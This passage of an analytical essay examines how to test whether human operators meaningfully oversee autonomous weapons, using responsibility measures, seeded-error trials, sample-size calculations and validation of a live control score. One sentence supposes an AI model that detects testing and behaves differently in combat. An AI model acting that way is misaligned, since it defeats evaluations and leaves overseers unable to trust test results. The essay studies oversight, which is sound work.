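This number does not show whether the operator helped. Suppose the machine mislabelled 50 objects of each kind. An expert who overrules exactly those 100 labels leaves no mistakes. A careless operator who overrules 100 labels at random, 50 of each kind, corrects about 10 mistakes and creates about 90 new ones, leaving about 180 mistakes instead of the machine's original 100. Both operators score 0.47, and an operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score 1.

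*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports a similar result from a laboratory. Sixty students judged whether rectangles came from a longer or a shorter group, with a red or green light as advice. Half the students judged poorly because their two groups overlapped heavily. When these students had an accurate light, their ideal share of the decisions was 12%, but their actual share was 46%. They trusted the light too little and would have done better by just following it.

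A low value can also mislead. If the machine makes no mistakes, an excellent supervisor who is ready to stop a bad attack still scores 0, because there is nothing to correct. Douer and Meyer calculate that even an ideal operator's share falls below 20% once the machine is more than twice as good at telling targets apart, and they conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be futile. The warning is fair, but a person who prevents one disaster in 10,000 attacks matters a great deal, even though they change almost none of the results.

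The model also gives the same value to an operator who must approve each attack and one who can only intervene, because it leaves out time and assumes the operator always acts rationally on the available information. It therefore does not capture the difference that inattention makes between the two.

The measure therefore covers only part of what a good supervisor needs. The operator with the coin meets only the first of the four requirements that *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists from earlier research: the power to affect the outcome, enough knowledge to recognise the risk, control over one's own actions (which fatigue can weaken), and the motivation to do the job properly.

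For single events, Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, propose two more measures. One estimates how much the person's own information, as opposed to the machine's, shaped the assessment of the situation. The other rates how reasonable the chosen action was, given everything the person knew:

$$\text{Reasonableness} = \frac{e^{U(\text{chosen action})}}{e^{U(\text{best action})}}$$

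Here *U* is the expected value of an action. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would probably score low on the first measure, because nearly all its information came from the system, and fairly high on the second. But an investigator would have to assign a number to the death of a friendly pilot, and the result depends on the scale used. An action that is one point worse than the best scores 0.37. If the investigator multiplies every value by ten, the same action scores less than 0.0001.

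The original measure is most useful as a warning. If the machine made many mistakes in a trial and the human share was still close to 0, the operators were contributing almost nothing.

### Planting errors for operators to find

A seeded-error trial supplies the right answers that the responsibility measure lacks. For a weapon that needs approval for each attack, it could work like this:

1. Testers collect mistakes that the targeting software made in earlier tests and build scenarios around them.
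2. They mix these into a stream of mostly correct recommendations, without telling the crews or their supervisors which are wrong.
3. Crews work full shifts in a simulator, with their normal equipment and procedures.
4. Testers record each decision, how long it took and what the operator looked at.
5. They count the wrong recommendations that the crews refused, and separately the right ones.

The errors need to be realistic because AI systems make mistakes in patterns that people do not detect by reviewing outputs, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out. An operator who notices that the software has called a bus a tank may still not notice when it marks as a target an army lorry that medics have started using as an ambulance.

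Testers should also find out why each error got through. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. If nothing on the screen showed the mistake, the crew needs another sensor. If the operator noticed it but pressed "abort" too late, more training in recognising vehicles will not help.

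It isn't enough to count refusals. Suppose two operators each receive 1,000 recommendations to attack, of which 100 are wrong:

| | Operator A, who refuses at random | Operator B, who checks the image |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations refused | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong attacks prevented | About 5 | 50 |
| Right attacks prevented | About 45 | 0 |
| Wrong attacks that go ahead | About 95 | 50 |

A ministry could truthfully report a 5% refusal rate for both A and B. If it then set 5% as a target, A's method would be the easiest way to meet it. Even B, who never refuses a good recommendation, approves half of the wrong ones.

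### How many errors a trial needs

Suppose the crews in a trial catch every seeded error. If they would miss a proportion *p* of such errors in the long run, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To support a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence, the trial must be large enough that crews with a 1% miss rate would get through it perfectly no more than 5% of the time:

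$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

The trial therefore needs about 300 seeded errors if the crews catch them all, and 473 if they miss one. A perfect score on 30 errors is evidence only that the miss rate is below about 10%.

The calculation assumes that one miss does not make another more likely. If a few crews were much weaker than the rest, this assumption would be wrong and the trial would need more errors. Showing all 300 errors to one skilled sergeant would reveal little about anyone else. The result also applies only to the conditions tested, so 300 errors caught in daylight are poor evidence about night attacks.

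Realistic trials take a long time. If the software is wrong once in 100 recommendations, crews must judge 30,000 recommendations to encounter 300 errors, which takes 500 hours at one recommendation a minute. Making one recommendation in ten wrong would cut this to 50 hours, but it would probably make the crews more alert than they would be in service.

Psychologists have studied this effect in visual searches. In Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students looked for a letter T among shapes resembling an L. Ordinarily, 10% of the displays contained a T. The researchers then gave 50 of the students an extra 50 displays, scattered among the ordinary ones, which all contained a T, and showed them where it was after each answer. The students then missed fewer Ts in the ordinary displays as well. Further experiments suggested that the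 extra displays helped by making targets seem more common, and that the benefit was largely limited to the kind of target they contained.

A trial with many planted errors may overstate how well crews catch errors in real use. Testers could run some crews at the realistic error rate and see how far performance falls. If they plant only misidentified vehicles, they should not assume that crews will also notice a wrong location.

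Airports already use seeded errors during real work. Their X-ray machines sometimes add an image of a gun or bomb to a picture of a passenger's bag, and screeners who miss too many have to retrain. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these images on average. But 51 screeners who rated a sample of 600 judged that 34% had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of the images projected onto loose items in trays but only 8% of those projected onto bags.

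Screeners who learn to recognise the fakes can score well without getting better at finding weapons, and gunners could do the same. The airport's 12% average miss rate also suggests 1% would be a very demanding standard for a weapons crew.

Armed forces should be more careful than airports about planting errors in live operations. A fictitious bomb in a suitcase cannot explode, but a crew that approves a fictitious target on a live system might launch a real missile. Armed forces should run such tests in a simulator, or on equipment with a physical block on the launcher.

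### Jamming, deception and too little time

Crews who catch errors in a quiet room may miss them in battle, so the trial should also vary the time available. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from an American advocacy group, proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before autonomous lethal force, with waivers for commanders and exclusions for urgent defence. Testers could randomly assign crews 2, 5, 15 or 60 seconds and count the errors they catch. Five seconds might be plenty for a tank in a desert but almost useless for a lorry in a town. If crews do no better with five seconds than with two, the proposed minimum would delay the use of force without adding much control.

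Devitt gives an example that could become a jamming test. A drone normally confirms a target through its own image recognition, a human operator and separate intelligence. If its communications fail, only the image recognition remains, and the drone may have to withdraw. Testers would cut the link at random moments and count any attacks the drone then made without authority. They could also place the most valuable target in the exercise 500 metres outside the permitted area and score the crews on targets destroyed, to see whether the limit holds when respecting it would lower their score.

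In a second example, a soldier in a tank is aiming at a building when the data feed shows civilians in front of it. An enemy has faked the feed to stop the attack, but by coincidence real civilians are walking past. The soldier makes the right decision by holding fire, but does so because of the fake feed, not the real people outside. Devitt applies the philosopher Robert Nozick's test, under which a belief counts as knowledge only if the person would not hold it if it were false. The soldier's belief fails this test because the soldier would believe civilians were there even if the street were empty.

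Testers can check whether a crew is relying on a false feed by running the scenario twice with that feed, once with civilians present and once without. A crew with a working second sensor should behave differently in the two runs. If testers ran only the version with civilians and scored the outcome, they would mistake a successful deception for good judgement.

If a weapon relies on an AI model that can detect when it is being tested, good test results are weaker evidence because the model may behave differently in combat.

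### What to compare the architecture with

A catch rate of 90% means little without a comparison. Testers could randomly assign crews to three arrangements and give them the same scenarios:

- the full architecture, with a live control score, checkpoints and automatic restrictions;
- a simpler one, with tight limits on area and time, a second sensor and approval for each attack;
- a human-operated weapon, for which people find and choose the targets themselves.

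If the full architecture prevented no more wrong attacks than the simpler one, its extra screens would bring no benefit and might even make things worse by taking up the operators' attention. Comparing the full architecture with the human-operated weapon would show whether it is any safer than what armed forces already have.

The comparison should last for weeks because people change as they get used to a machine. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviews 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice, most of them medical, and finds that only 51 dealt with such changes. It proposes a design in which some people have the advice throughout, some never have it, and the others gain or lose it at different times.

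Suppose such a trial with gun crews gave these invented results in its fourth week:

| Crew's experience with the advice | Targets judged correctly, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 70 |
| Received it for the first time that day | 85 |
| Had it for all four weeks | 75 |
| Had it until that day, then lost it | 62 |

The advice produces an immediate gain of 15, but habituation removes 10 of that, leaving a lasting gain of 5. Crews who lose the advice do worse by 8 than crews who never had it. A one-day trial would have shown only the gain of 15. The last row matters most for jamming, when crews would have to work without the machine.

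Defenders would have a strong case if experienced crews caught most errors seeded at realistic rates, and if automatic approval led to many more wrong attacks. Critics would have a strong case if crews caught few of the errors and automatic approval made no difference to the number of wrong attacks.

A mixed result is also quite possible. The weapon might hit fewer wrong targets than a human-operated one, but do just as well when testers automate every approval. The defenders would be right that the weapon is safer, and the critics that the operator's control is nominal. Wood could still call this meaningful human control if the limits the commander set in advance had reduced the errors. Roff and Moyes probably could not, at least for a long search, because they want a human judgement about each attack. More data would not resolve that disagreement, or the objection of principle to machines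 selecting people to kill.

### Whether the live score predicts anything

A control score that changes what a weapon may do needs its own test. In Sahoo's framework, the dashboard alerts the commander when fewer than 70% of the drones are responsive and consistent, or when less than 30% of the irreversibility budget remains. These thresholds do not come from experiments. Sahoo suggests calibrating the measures with AgentBench and ToolEmu, but both were built to evaluate software agents, so they cannot show whether a commander has lost track of a real mission. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns more generally that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance.

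Testers would first have to define a loss of control without using the score. They might count any mission in which a drone fails to obey a stop order within 30 seconds, or in which the operator cannot say what the drone is about to do. They would then run simulated missions in which the system recorded the score but did not act on it. If low scores triggered restrictions, the restrictions might prevent failures that would otherwise have occurred, and accurate low scores would look like false alarms.

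Suppose 20 out of 1,000 simulated missions end in a loss of control. The score falls below 0.6 beforehand in 16 of them, but also in 98 of the 980 missions that go well. An alarm set at 0.6 would then catch 80% of the failures, but only 16 of the 114 alarms, or 14%, would be followed by a loss of control. Commanders might accept that many false alarms for surveillance drones, but they would probably look for a way to switch the score off for drones that protect troops under fire.

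The score should also predict failures better than the time since the operator last checked in does alone. If it does not, the other five measures add little. Testers should set the thresholds on one group of missions and check them on another; otherwise the score may fit only accidents that have already happened. Both groups should include missions in which the operator and the drones agree on a target that does not exist, since the agreement measure cannot detect a shared mistake.

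### Who could run the trials, and what exists so far

Pentagon rules already come close to requiring such a trial. A DoD (2024) test manual tells testers to evaluate users' ability to "recognize and react to unexpected" system behaviour. It also requires testing the system with data that developers never see and attacking it with poisoned or misleading data. But the manual does not set how many errors users should face or how many they may miss.

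It also does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, because testing procedures for them are not yet mature. This excludes the language-model agents for which Sahoo designed the Control Quality Score.

The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) is the natural body to run the trials in the United States, though it would need more staff after the cuts of 2025. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes the office's evaluations as "timely, rigorous, and independent." DoD's *DTE of AS Guidebook* (2025), which covers tests earlier in development, also calls for independent government testing and advises engineers to build the means of testing an autonomous system into its design. For seeded errors, the design could include a way to feed false targets into the operator's screen without affecting the launcher.

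Allied forces could run the same scenarios to check each other's results. Universities could test the less secret parts, such as screen layouts and time limits, with serving or retired crews. Whoever runs the trial should publish the pass mark beforehand, because a ministry that sees the results first could choose a standard its weapon meets.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of testing compliance with the European Union's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems but does not cover military ones. Checklists are cheap, but confirming that a system has a stop button does not show that anyone will press it in time. Experiments can show this, but they are expensive, their results may not carry over to other settings, and it is unclear how often to repeat them. Langer and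 colleagues suggest combining the two. An armed force could use a checklist to reject weapons that lack basic controls, then test the rest in a trial with deliberately planted errors to see whether operators catch them, and repeat part of the trial after each major software update.

The published evidence is still far from this. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes research on AI oversight as mostly either controlled studies of artificial tasks or conceptual work. Research relevant to weapons fits that description. In the controlled studies, cadets identified pictures of aircraft and students sorted rectangles. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), which demonstrates Douer and Meyer's measure, describes itself as a proof of concept, and Sahoo's river crossing is invented.

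No armed force appears to have published a seeded-error trial of a complete governance architecture for an autonomous weapon. Some may have run one in secret, and an untested architecture may still work. But neither side can yet cite results that would settle how much difference the people in these systems make.
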